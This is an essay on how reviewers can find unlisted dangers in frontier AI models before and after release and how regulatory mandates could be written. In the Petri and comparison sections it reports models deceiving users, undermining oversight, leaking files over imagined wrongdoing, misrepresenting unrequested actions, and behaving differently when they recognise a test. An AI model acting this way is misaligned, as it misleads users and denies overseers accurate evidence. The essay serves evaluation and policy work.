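Reviewers cannot read an AI model's capabilities directly, and test results depend on the wording of the request, the tools available and how long the model can work. A model that fails to design a virus might succeed once a tester connects it to specialised software. Its developer can also retrain it after the review. Reviewers can confirm that a paper contains no bomb design, but after testing a model they can usually say only that nobody managed to get one from it.

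Breit's committee had to consider what an enemy might learn from an article on fission. Reviewers of an AI model also have to consider what the model itself might do, such as break into a laboratory's computers, because a model, unlike a paper, can take actions.

A released model can be easier to control than a published paper. Once the *Physical Review* had printed the neptunium letter, nobody could get it back, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, or limit it to certain customers. A developer loses this control after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that people need to run it themselves. Review before release matters most for models whose weights will be published because, as with the fission papers, publication can't be undone.

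The law on prior restraint might also apply differently to AI releases. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that encryption source code was speech, but the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Model weights are even further from ordinary speech, since nobody can read them for their meaning. A developer could still argue that publishing them is expression, and a court might well treat an order against publishing weights differently from an order to stop selling access to a model.

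## How can reviewers find dangers that are not on the list?

A list of hazards contains only the dangers its writers thought of. Reviewers can look for others by analysing how people will use a model, letting experts or other models explore it, comparing it with earlier models, and watching it after release. Statistical methods can then roughly estimate how much the search has missed. Even together, these methods can't show that a model has no unknown dangers.

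### Working back from the harm

Engineers in aviation, rail and defence use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to work out how a complicated system could become dangerous. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes using it for frontier AI because developers' safety frameworks mention only unstructured ways to identify hazards, such as workshops and discussions with experts.

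STPA has four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that would cause a loss under worst-case conditions. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Fourth, they ask why that might happen.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that hospitals will use to order medicines. The loss to avoid is a patient's death, and one hazard is that a ward runs out of a drug its patients need. In the diagram, the AI agent sends orders to a wholesaler, a pharmacist can cancel them, and a database tells the agent how much stock is left. The analysts consider four ways in which the agent's orders could be unsafe:

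- It does not order a drug that the ward needs.
- It orders the wrong thing, such as the wrong strength.
- It orders too late, or before the pharmacist has checked the request.
- It stops ordering too soon, or goes on for too long.

Some of the reasons are mundane. A nurse might take the last box without updating the database, or a pharmacist might approve a wrong order because the previous 500 were right. But by asking why an agent would keep ordering for too long, the analysts could also find a stranger reason. If a thousand hospitals use the same model and a newspaper reports a possible shortage, every copy might start stocking up on the same morning and not stop until the wholesalers run out. Tests for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would all miss this, because no criminal has misused the model and no agent has disobeyed anyone. The analysts could then propose a test in which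 many copies of the model buy from the same simulated wholesaler.

STPA only identifies possible dangers, and someone still has to test whether the model poses them. It is also unclear how many more dangers it finds than a good workshop would. Mylius shows that STPA can add causes of failure to an existing safety argument for an AI agent, but that argument was never meant to be exhaustive.

STPA takes time, though less than its reputation suggests. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Five months is much longer than most release reviews, but analysts can start before the model exists and reuse much of the work for its successors. A bigger problem is that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and nobody can draw a diagram for each. STPA therefore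 suits a few important uses that the developer already expects.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear power stations, can begin with the model instead of a particular use. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors go through a model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the things it can act on. For each, they trace how it could lead to harm, estimate the likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. This makes it harder to assess only the hazards that are already widely discussed.

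The estimates are broad bands, often spanning a factor of ten. For example, assessors might give an accident a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, and expect it to kill between 100 and 1,000 people. The expected toll is then between 0.01 and 1 death a year, a hundredfold range. That is still enough to rank the accident above one whose expected toll is at most 0.001 deaths a year. Nuclear engineers can make more precise estimates because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, so the estimates for AI are mostly expert judgment. For dangers that nobody can foresee, Wisakanto and colleagues can only advise leaving a generous margin.

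### Experts without a test list

People who explore the model itself may come across behaviour they would never have imagined when analysing it on paper. In an open-ended exploration, reviewers recruit people from many fields, give them access to the model for a fixed time and let them choose their own tasks. The explorers report anything that surprises them, including behaviour they can't classify. A second person then tries to reproduce each finding, and if the finding is real and worrying, the reviewers turn it into a repeatable test.

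The choice of experts matters as much as the number. Suppose each of 20 experts has an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular danger. There is then an 88% chance that at least one will notice it. If all 20 are software engineers who think alike, the chance could be close to 10%, because whatever one misses, the others will probably miss too.

Someone also has to recognise a danger when they see it. McMillan and Abelson made neptunium in 1940 without recognising the danger. Similarly, a chemist might ignore a model's odd remarks to a lonely user, and a psychologist could read a recipe for a nerve agent without knowing whether it would work.

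Explorers are expensive. Twenty experts working for two weeks at $150 an hour would cost $240,000, not counting the cost of the model or the staff who check the findings. They can run only a few hundred or a few thousand sessions, so they will usually miss rare behaviour, and two weeks is too short to see slow effects on users. Because each explorer does something different, their results are hard to compare from one model to the next.

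A vague finding is also easy to ignore, as happened with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o's sycophantic update. Reviewers need a way to follow up on such hunches. For example, a tester could get two more days and a colleague's help to turn a hunch into a test.

### Models that invent tasks for other models

AI models can explore a model's capabilities far more cheaply than people can. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist starts with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and proposes a new kind of task, with instructions and a way to mark the answers. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks already collected and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject then attempts the task several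 times, and the system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness. This process repeats thousands of times, and the scientist sees a sample of the collected tasks each time it invents another.

When OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. The model solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row. Each task cost about 10 cents to create, so the whole run would have cost roughly $500 even if discarded proposals cost as much as the tasks that were kept.

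The choice of scientist model made a large difference. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented the tasks for GPT-4o, the system found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, and many of the tasks were odder and more interdisciplinary. Reviewers should therefore use several scientist models, for the same reason that they should recruit experts from several fields.

People who checked a sample of GPT-4o's tasks thought 92.2% were clear and valid. Their marking mostly agreed with the automatic marking, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement). But the automatic marking was slightly too generous and agreed less with people's marking on very difficult tasks. This is a serious weakness for a safety review, because the most dangerous abilities, such as designing a virus, are very difficult to check.

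These experiments found skills and weaknesses, but no new hazard category. The tasks were ordinary text questions with a single reply, so they would not show what a model does when it works by itself for a day. Someone would also have to go through the 1,330 tasks and decide which skills could do harm. The scientist might have similar blind spots to the subject, especially when both are the same model, and it might refuse to invent dangerous tasks. Lu and colleagues recommend using the system alongside existing safety tests, and expect more capable models to perform better as the scientist.

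The search was also far from finished. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new.

### Agents that probe behaviour

For propensities, a better tool is an auditing agent, a model that puts another model into invented situations and watches what it does. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source version. A researcher writes a seed, which describes a situation in a few sentences. The auditor then simulates the users, documents and software tools that the other model interacts with, and it can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript, and the researcher reads the most interesting ones.

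Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. It used five models as auditors, which produced 555 transcripts for each model under test. The same five models judged every transcript, giving 2,775 scores per tested model. The runs revealed models deceiving people, undermining oversight and helping with misuse.

They also revealed a behavior that most people would not have thought to list. Models working inside imaginary companies sometimes tried to report their employer to outsiders for wrongdoing, even when there had been none. In one situation, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and its documents said this was harmless. A model that leaks a company's private files because it misunderstood them could do real damage. The researchers then varied the situations to find the causes. Models were much more likely to report wrongdoing when they worked independently, and when the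 company's leaders were involved.

Petri speeds up this sort of exploration. One test that had taken Anthropic's researchers more than an afternoon to build took about 15 minutes to recreate. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since combined it with Bloom, a tool that examines a chosen behaviour in more depth. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any developer.

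The system depends heavily on the seeds. In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that models were poor at inventing realistic situations, though good at producing variations on a human's idea. Petri's early results therefore mostly show how widely models can explore an idea once someone has had it, though newer models may be better at inventing their own. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, some of them about AI agents colluding with one another, a danger that few benchmarks and hazard lists cover. The company advises people writing seeds to draw on real incidents, read other research and talk to colleagues. Open-ended exploration by experts would be another good source of ideas for seeds.

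The judge is another weak point. Petri's standard judge scores 36 features of a transcript, including a catch-all for anything that might be concerning, so it can flag a problem that has no name yet. But judges differ in what they rate as concerning, and GPT-5 tended to rate OpenAI's models as better behaved than other judges did. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the background material given to an automated auditor can also affect what it draws out of a model.

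Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic made Petri's situations more realistic, which in the median case nearly halved the rate at which Claude models mentioned that they might be in a test. The AI Security Institute built its own, more realistic version for coding agents. However, Anthropic also found that some models overlooked the temptation in its more realistic situations because it was hidden among ordinary work. These models took fewer surprising actions as a result, which a reviewer could mistake for better behaviour.

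Reviewers can check whether an auditing method works by trying it on a model with a known hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques this way. In one setup, Petri holds about 318 conversations with such a model, a judge ranks them by how concerning and how bizarre they are, and the investigating agent can read the top 50. Ranking by bizarreness is useful in any search for unlisted dangers because nobody has to name the danger beforehand. A reviewer whose method missed most of the planted behaviours would have little reason to trust a clean result on a new model. Success would be weaker evidence, since somebody thought of every planted behaviour, and real unknown dangers may be harder to spot.

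### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Reviewers can look for anything that has changed between the old and new models, without deciding in advance what would be harmful. They give both models the same tasks, sort the results by how much the two differ, and read the transcripts with the largest differences. A change might be harmless, but reviewers can use it to decide what to investigate.

When Anthropic did this with the 181 seeds in Petri 2.0, the newer models mostly behaved better than their predecessors. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro said that it might be in a test notably more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. That gives reviewers a reason to trust the newer model's good behaviour in tests a little less, though it is not a harm in itself. Reading the transcripts can also show how two behaviours are connected. xAI's Grok 4 had a high score for deceiving users, and in the transcripts it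 repeatedly did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented this when questioned.

The main drawback is the time it takes people to separate real changes from chance. Each model in that exercise produced 362 transcripts. Suppose a behaviour appears in seven of the old model's transcripts and 14 of the new one's. Its rate has doubled, but a difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. If reviewers compare 36 features at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about two to look different even when nothing has changed. To catch these false alarms, they can run fresh tests on whatever the first comparison flags.

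A comparison can't reveal a danger that both models share, and it can miss a slow drift. If a model's tendency to flatter users rises by 5% with each of ten releases, no single comparison would look alarming, but the total increase would be 63%. Reviewers should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed older one. Old tasks have a similar limitation, because they only test what people thought to ask the old model. When Lu and colleagues moved from GPT-4o to a weaker model, Llama 3-8B, they reused the existing tasks and also ran a new search.

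General capability scores, which combine results from many subjects, can help reviewers decide how thoroughly to search. If a developer's last three models each gained about three points and the new one gains nine, it can probably do things that its predecessors could not, and some of them may be dangerous. Reviewers could then reopen categories they had planned to skip and extend the open-ended exploration. A model that is much better at one subject than its general score would predict also deserves attention. Using these scores adds almost no work, since developers usually calculate them anyway.

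But reviewers should still do the search when a model's score is ordinary, because the score may not reflect a specialist skill or a tendency to overstep instructions.

### How much did the search miss?

Suppose reviewers run 500 exploratory sessions with a model and find 40 kinds of harmful behaviour. Twelve kinds appeared in only one session each, and eight in exactly two. The reviewers want to know whether to continue.

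The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next session will show a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of sessions, which here gives 12/500, or 2.4%. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), Good published the method in 1953, reporting on his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

This works because the next session should be about as likely to contain a new kind of behaviour as each of the 500 sessions was to contain a kind that the other 499 do not. If no session contains two of the one-off kinds, exactly 12 sessions contain a kind found in no other, so the chance is about 2.4%.

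If kind *i* has probability pᵢ of appearing in any session, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n sessions is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected total probability of the kinds that n − 1 sessions would miss. With 500 sessions, the estimate is therefore correct on average for the kinds that 499 sessions would miss and very slightly too high for those that all 500 would miss.

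By the same reasoning, the next session has a 2 × 8/500, or 3.2%, chance of showing a kind that has appeared exactly once before. The chance that it will show something the reviewers have seen at most once, and so know little about, is therefore roughly 5.6%.

The estimate also helps reviewers decide when to stop. At 2.4% a session, they should expect to find the next new kind after about 42 more sessions. At $50 a session, that would cost about $2,100, which is cheap if the remaining dangers could be serious. But 12 is a small number, so the estimate is rough. Its standard error is approximately √(f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n)/n, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. Here that is about 1.05 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of 0.3% to 4.5%.

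The reviewers might also want to know how many kinds exist in total. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) traces the usual minimum estimate to Chao, who published it in 1984 and whose formula ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of kinds already seen:

40 + 12²/(2 × 8) = 49

If every kind were equally common, we could estimate the number of unseen kinds from the numbers seen once and twice, and the estimate would be nine. Some kinds are surely rarer than others, so more than nine are probably missing. The true total could be 50 or 500, because kinds too rare to appear don't affect the counts.

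### What the estimate assumes

Software testers already use the Good–Turing method. *STADS* (2018) treats each input that an automatic testing program generates as an animal an ecologist catches, and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The chance that the next input reveals a new species is a measure of the remaining risk. *STADS* also covers cases in which one input belongs to several species. In an AI review, one session might reveal several new kinds of harm. The 2.4% would then be the average number of new kinds per session, which is slightly higher than the chance of seeing at least one.

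The estimate applies only to future sessions that resemble the past ones. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that an automatic tester's chance of hitting a fault depends on how it generates inputs and may have little to do with how often people encounter the fault. They would count reports from real users who try the software before release. Likewise, if 500 sessions with Petri's auditing agent give an estimate of 2.4%, that is the chance that the agent's next session will show something new. Users may be more or less likely to see something new in theirs. If their sessions did resemble the agent's, a model with a million sessions a day would show people unfamiliar kinds of harm about 24,000 times a day.

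Attackers are even less like a random sample, because they deliberately search for failures and share what they find. A jailbreak that never came up in 500 sessions could reach thousands of people within a day of someone posting it online.

The sessions also need to be independent. When *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* compared the estimate with real text, the estimate was not fully accurate, probably because words come in clumps. Testers' discoveries come in clumps too. Someone who finds a jailbreak will usually try it again, so a kind seen once is soon seen six times, and the estimate falls even though nobody has looked anywhere new. Reviewers can avoid this by leaving follow-up sessions out of the count.

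The result depends on what reviewers count as one kind of behaviour. Suppose six of the 12 one-off behaviours are all forms of dangerous medical advice. If the reviewers merge them, they have 35 kinds, of which only six appeared once. The Good–Turing estimate drops to 1.2% and Chao's minimum total to about 37. Reviewers should define the kinds before they count, or someone could improve the numbers just by merging categories. They also need new sessions after any retraining, because the old counts describe the earlier model.

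Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe their estimate as an upper bound on users' risk, but that is true only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of the simulated samples. They also tested the method only on invented data.

Finally, the Good–Turing estimate does not measure severity. It uses only how often each kind of behaviour appeared, and it gives every unseen kind the same probability. The counts would be identical whether the 12 one-off behaviours were rude jokes or instructions for making nerve agents. The most serious dangers may also be too rare to affect the estimate. A behaviour that occurs once in 10 million sessions has a one in 20,000 chance of appearing in 500 sessions. If it could start an epidemic, it would matter more than everything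 the reviewers found, yet it would barely change the estimate. A low estimate is therefore a good reason to stop that kind of search, but it does not show that the model is safe.

### What a model knows but has not shown

Similar methods can estimate how much of what a model can do has not yet appeared in testing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine language models to name mathematical theorems, 20 at a time, in 30,000 separate requests. They checked the answers against reference works, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then estimated how many more theorems each model would name if they asked 100 times as many questions.

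GPT-4o named 702 genuine theorems, and the estimated total it had learned, including those it did not name, was 1,189. GPT-3.5, an older model, named 868, but its estimated total was only 1,064. So GPT-4o had probably learned more theorems, even though it named fewer. If the same happened with dangerous knowledge, a reviewer who compared only what appeared in two models' answers could misjudge which model was more dangerous.

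Li and colleagues say that models typically express only 20% to 50% of what they know. That range is too low for theorems, where seven of the nine models had already shown more than half of their estimated total, though the shares were often lower for diseases. Predicting the answers to 100 times as many questions is also a very long extrapolation. The method needs a reference work for checking answers, but nobody has a complete catalogue of dangerous ideas.

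### Forecasting rare behaviour

Reviewers can also miss a dangerous behaviour because they test too few requests. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests. In 1,000 test requests, reviewers have about a 1% chance of seeing it. Over a million requests after release, it is almost certain to happen, probably about ten times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate the probability that a request will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it did. To do this, they either ask many times or use the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Most of the estimates are tiny, but some requests are far more dangerous than others. They take the ten most dangerous requests, fit a line to how the risk grows with the number of requests, and extend it to larger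 numbers.

If p is the probability for the most dangerous of n requests, the line is

−log(−log p) = α + β log n

where the test results determine α and β. Suppose the worst of ten requests produces a harmful answer once in 100 million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The formula then predicts one in 100 for the worst of 100,000 requests, and one in ten for the worst of 10 million. A reviewer who had tried each of the 1,000 requests once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

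The researchers tested this with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-100 risk, but not to set a precise threshold. Across a wider range of tests, the method underestimated the worst request's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Its accuracy also depends on users' requests resembling the test requests, so an attacker with a new technique could easily make the forecasts wrong.

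This method can't discover a new category, because someone has to name the behaviour before anyone can measure its probability. It is most useful just after an expert or an auditing agent has seen a strange behaviour once, when reviewers can use the method to estimate whether that behaviour would be rare or happen every day after release.

### Watching the model after release

Users far outnumber reviewers and will always try things that reviewers did not. Monitoring after release is therefore the last chance to find a new hazard category, and the only method that uses the real mix of requests. A developer can use software to flag suspicious conversations, group similar ones, and pass on any group that fits no existing category for people to read. If the behaviour is harmful, the developer names it, writes a test for it and runs the test on the next model before release. The seeds that people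 write for Petri after reading about a real incident work in the same way.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a developer has to examine about 300,000 conversations (three divided by the behaviour's frequency). One person reading a conversation a minute for eight hours a day would need 625 working days. Software therefore has to do most of the reading. It will miss some of the same things that Petri's judge misses, so it makes sense for people to read a small random sample of the conversations it did not flag, if privacy rules allow it.

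Some harms don't show up in any single conversation. A user's growing dependence on a chatbot might be visible only over months, and if a thousand hospitals together emptied the wholesalers, each order would still look reasonable. Developers also need reports from users, doctors, businesses and the police. These reports are useful for noticing new problems but a poor way to count them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that a software bug report doesn't show how many people encountered the fault. If a database had only one entry per problem, every problem would look like a one-off, so a Good–Turing estimate based on it would be meaningless.

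Monitoring finds a danger only after people have been exposed to it, which would be too late for a model that helped someone release a virus. It also works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can't see what people do with their own copies of published weights.

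## How should a reviewer's mandate be written?

Reviewers will never find every danger before release, so a good mandate also has to deal with dangers its drafters did not foresee. The most detailed text in use is Europe's Code of Practice under the EU AI Act. US federal measures are voluntary, though AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Democrats will have a chance to change this when they take control of Congress in 2027. They will have several competing drafts to choose from.

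### Which models, and when

The simplest trigger is the amount of computing used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can work this out before training starts, with little room for dispute. But the threshold goes out of date quickly, and the experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's Code warned that hundreds of models might pass it within a few years.

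Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for American rules adds a test of company size. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, the rules would cover models above 10²⁵ operations only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would spare start-ups a lot of paperwork, but it would also exempt one whose model could design viruses.

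A trigger based on capability follows the danger more closely. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked for rules of this kind in September, with evaluations before deployment. But someone has to test a model's capabilities to know whether the trigger applies. A short screening test can solve this if it covers every category on the list. The screening under Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking.

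The mandate must also specify whether review comes before release or before the developer's own staff use the model. After the summer's incidents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for more examination before both internal use and release. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30 with an outline that includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. OpenAI already requires its own safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers.

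Developers change their internal models constantly, so a full outside review of each version is impractical. The Code sensibly has developers run lighter tests at points they define in advance, such as when a model reaches a certain amount of training or gets new tools, and make a full assessment before release. If they later make a material change to a released model, they must complete a new assessment before customers get the new version.

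### The core list

With a short core list of hazards, developers know which tests to build and officials can set thresholds. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists three: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Anthropic's June proposal lists four: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up other dangers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

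Small differences in wording can leave large gaps. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that in October Anthropic privately offered lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model over the danger of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. On the reported wording, the government could not block a model for being able to help someone kill hundreds of people with a nerve agent, because that is a chemical weapon. Automated research, which was on Anthropic's list in June, is not a ground for blocking a model either.

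Each entry also needs to specify whether reviewers should test capability, propensity, safeguards or all three. Otherwise, a reviewer who tests only one can truthfully report having tested for cyber risk.

### Europe's two residual clauses

A residual clause allows or requires a reviewer to examine serious dangers that the mandate does not name. The EU has one for developers and another for independent scientists.

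Under the Code, developers must look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. When listing candidate risks, they must consider what is known about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant warnings from the EU's AI Office or its Scientific Panel of independent experts. They can also search incident databases, interview specialists or survey the people a model affects.

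Suppose psychiatrists publish evidence that a popular chatbot worsens some users' delusions. Another developer about to release a similar model would have to consider this evidence even though the Code has no category for delusions, but it could conclude that the risk was not systemic and do no further tests. The developer has to describe its search for risks to the AI Office, but the Code does not clearly require it to give a reason for each risk it rejected. Meeting such a requirement would take perhaps a page of writing, and officials could then see which dangers a company had considered and dismissed.

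Companies can also comply with a duty like this by copying existing text. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides free sample wording, drawn mainly from the Code. In a later version, METR (2025) warned that it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

The other residual clause, Article 90 of the AI Act, does not depend on the developer. It lets the Scientific Panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and if necessary require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

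Article 90 contains no list of hazards, so the panel could raise an alert about a danger that nobody had thought of when the Act passed. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and outside scientists seldom see unreleased models, so most alerts would probably concern models that people already use. A mandate benefits from having both the developer's search, which happens earlier and draws on much better information, and the panel, which has no commercial reason to play a danger down.

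### Who can change the list

OpenAI was able to remove persuasion from its main safety policy in 2025 by publishing a new version. A legislature would need months or years to make a similar change to a list of hazards set in law. That delay protects the list from changes made for a company's convenience, but it also slows the response to new dangers.

The Code's chairs recommended a middle course, with regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. They also complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the Office's work, and they proposed a foresight unit to do this. Without such monitoring, the Office could fail to notice when an emergency update is needed.

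*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short American policy proposal, would have several agencies write the list together. The standards body NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. They would base the levels on the Energy Department's system for nuclear hazards, publish them within six months and check them against real incidents. Several agencies together should notice more than the NSA would alone, although any of them could delay the others. The proposal has no procedure for adding a fourth hazard.

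It would make sense to let officials add a hazard to the mandate quickly but only temporarily, and remove one only after publishing their reasons and hearing objections. A mistaken addition wastes some testing time until it expires, while a mistaken removal could go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt.

### Time and access

The Code's terms for outside evaluators are unusually generous. Developers must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning of both where it is available. Developers may not train their models on the tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. The Code makes an exception for models no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment.

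But these terms apply to monitoring after release. The AI Office itself receives the developer's full report only by the day the model goes on the market, and it can allow another 15 business days if the developer supplies a shorter interim report. Officials could therefore receive the full argument for a model's safety three weeks after its release.

A fixed review period before release gives reviewers an earlier look, but a developer can waste much of it by handing over the wrong version or answering questions slowly. The mandate should set the period to begin on the day the reviewer has everything on a stated list.

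*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would avoid the rush by placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and to models still in development. This is probably the best way to catch dangers that arise before release, but it needs a lot of people. Ten examiners at each of six companies would make 60, and the government already struggles to staff its testing centre. Examiners who spend years at the same company may also come to see things its way, so they would need to rotate.

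### Who sets the standard and who applies it

*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported that in November an expert panel appointed by California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. To prepare for this, the state had recently passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

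The panel also wanted the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies choose. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to get more work.

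Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rules out paying for a favorable finding, but an evaluator will still want next year's contract. If developers paid into a common fund and officials assigned the work, an evaluator could report problems without losing a customer. The officials would need to know enough to match evaluators to models, so that they did not assign a software firm to examine a biology model.

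The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. Its proposal follows FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorise them. However, the centres depend on government funding, and the federation chose its example centres for their experience with AI and cybersecurity, so a review of biological risks would need other assessors.

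A federal mandate can also narrow the list of hazards by overriding state law. Anthropic's bill would displace some state rules on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If a federal law left out manipulation and barred California from reviewing models for it, nobody in the United States could require a test for it. Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, which avoids this problem but leaves developers with several sets of rules.

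### Results and opinions

Accountants distinguish between two kinds of work that AI reviews often blur. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on the exact checks beforehand, and the accountant reports only the results. For example, the accountant might compare 50 invoices with delivery records and report that three did not match. In an assurance engagement, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on the whole subject, such as whether a company's accounts are fair. A cheaper version, limited assurance, ends with a statement that nothing came to the accountant's attention suggesting a serious error.

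SecureBio's count of the biology requests that GPT-6 Astra refused is a result. Whether Astra's biology safeguards were adequate is a matter of opinion, and OpenAI's leadership made that judgment.

Agreed procedures are quick and easy to repeat, and they leave an official little room to punish a company. But nobody takes responsibility for whether they were the right procedures. An accountant hired to check 50 invoices, for example, has no duty to ask whether cash is missing. A reviewer who gives an opinion is answerable for such gaps, but an opinion needs accepted criteria, which accountants have and AI evaluators mostly do not. Brundage (2026) starts from the problem that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

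It seems best for the mandate to ask for results where the tests are good, as in cyber, and for a limited opinion where they are poor. An opinion that "nothing came to our attention" is worth very little unless readers know how hard the evaluator looked. The report therefore needs a scope statement that lists the model versions, the dangers examined, the hours spent on each, the access refused and the tests left out. Readers should be able to see, for example, that an evaluator spent 400 hours on hacking and six on manipulation.

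The Code requires something similar in developers' reports to the AI Office, including at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops a developer from showing only its model's best results. But if a model misbehaves in 2% of its transcripts, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including an example. Officials would need about 150 for a 95% chance. They can ask for more samples, and should do so when a test looks for rare behaviour.

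### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer has to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the reviewer looks for flaws in the argument. Regulators have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced them for its models.

For an AI model, the main claim might be that release will not create an unacceptable risk of serious harm. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent, or that it could but its safeguards would prevent this. One of these claims has to be that no other serious danger exists. A developer that has never looked for unlisted dangers has no evidence for this claim, so the reviewer can reject the case without first finding such a danger.

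The Code already requires much of this. A developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The second requirement is especially useful because it lets everyone see when the justification has failed. For example, a justification that depends on users being unable to retrain the model fails once the developer publishes the weights.

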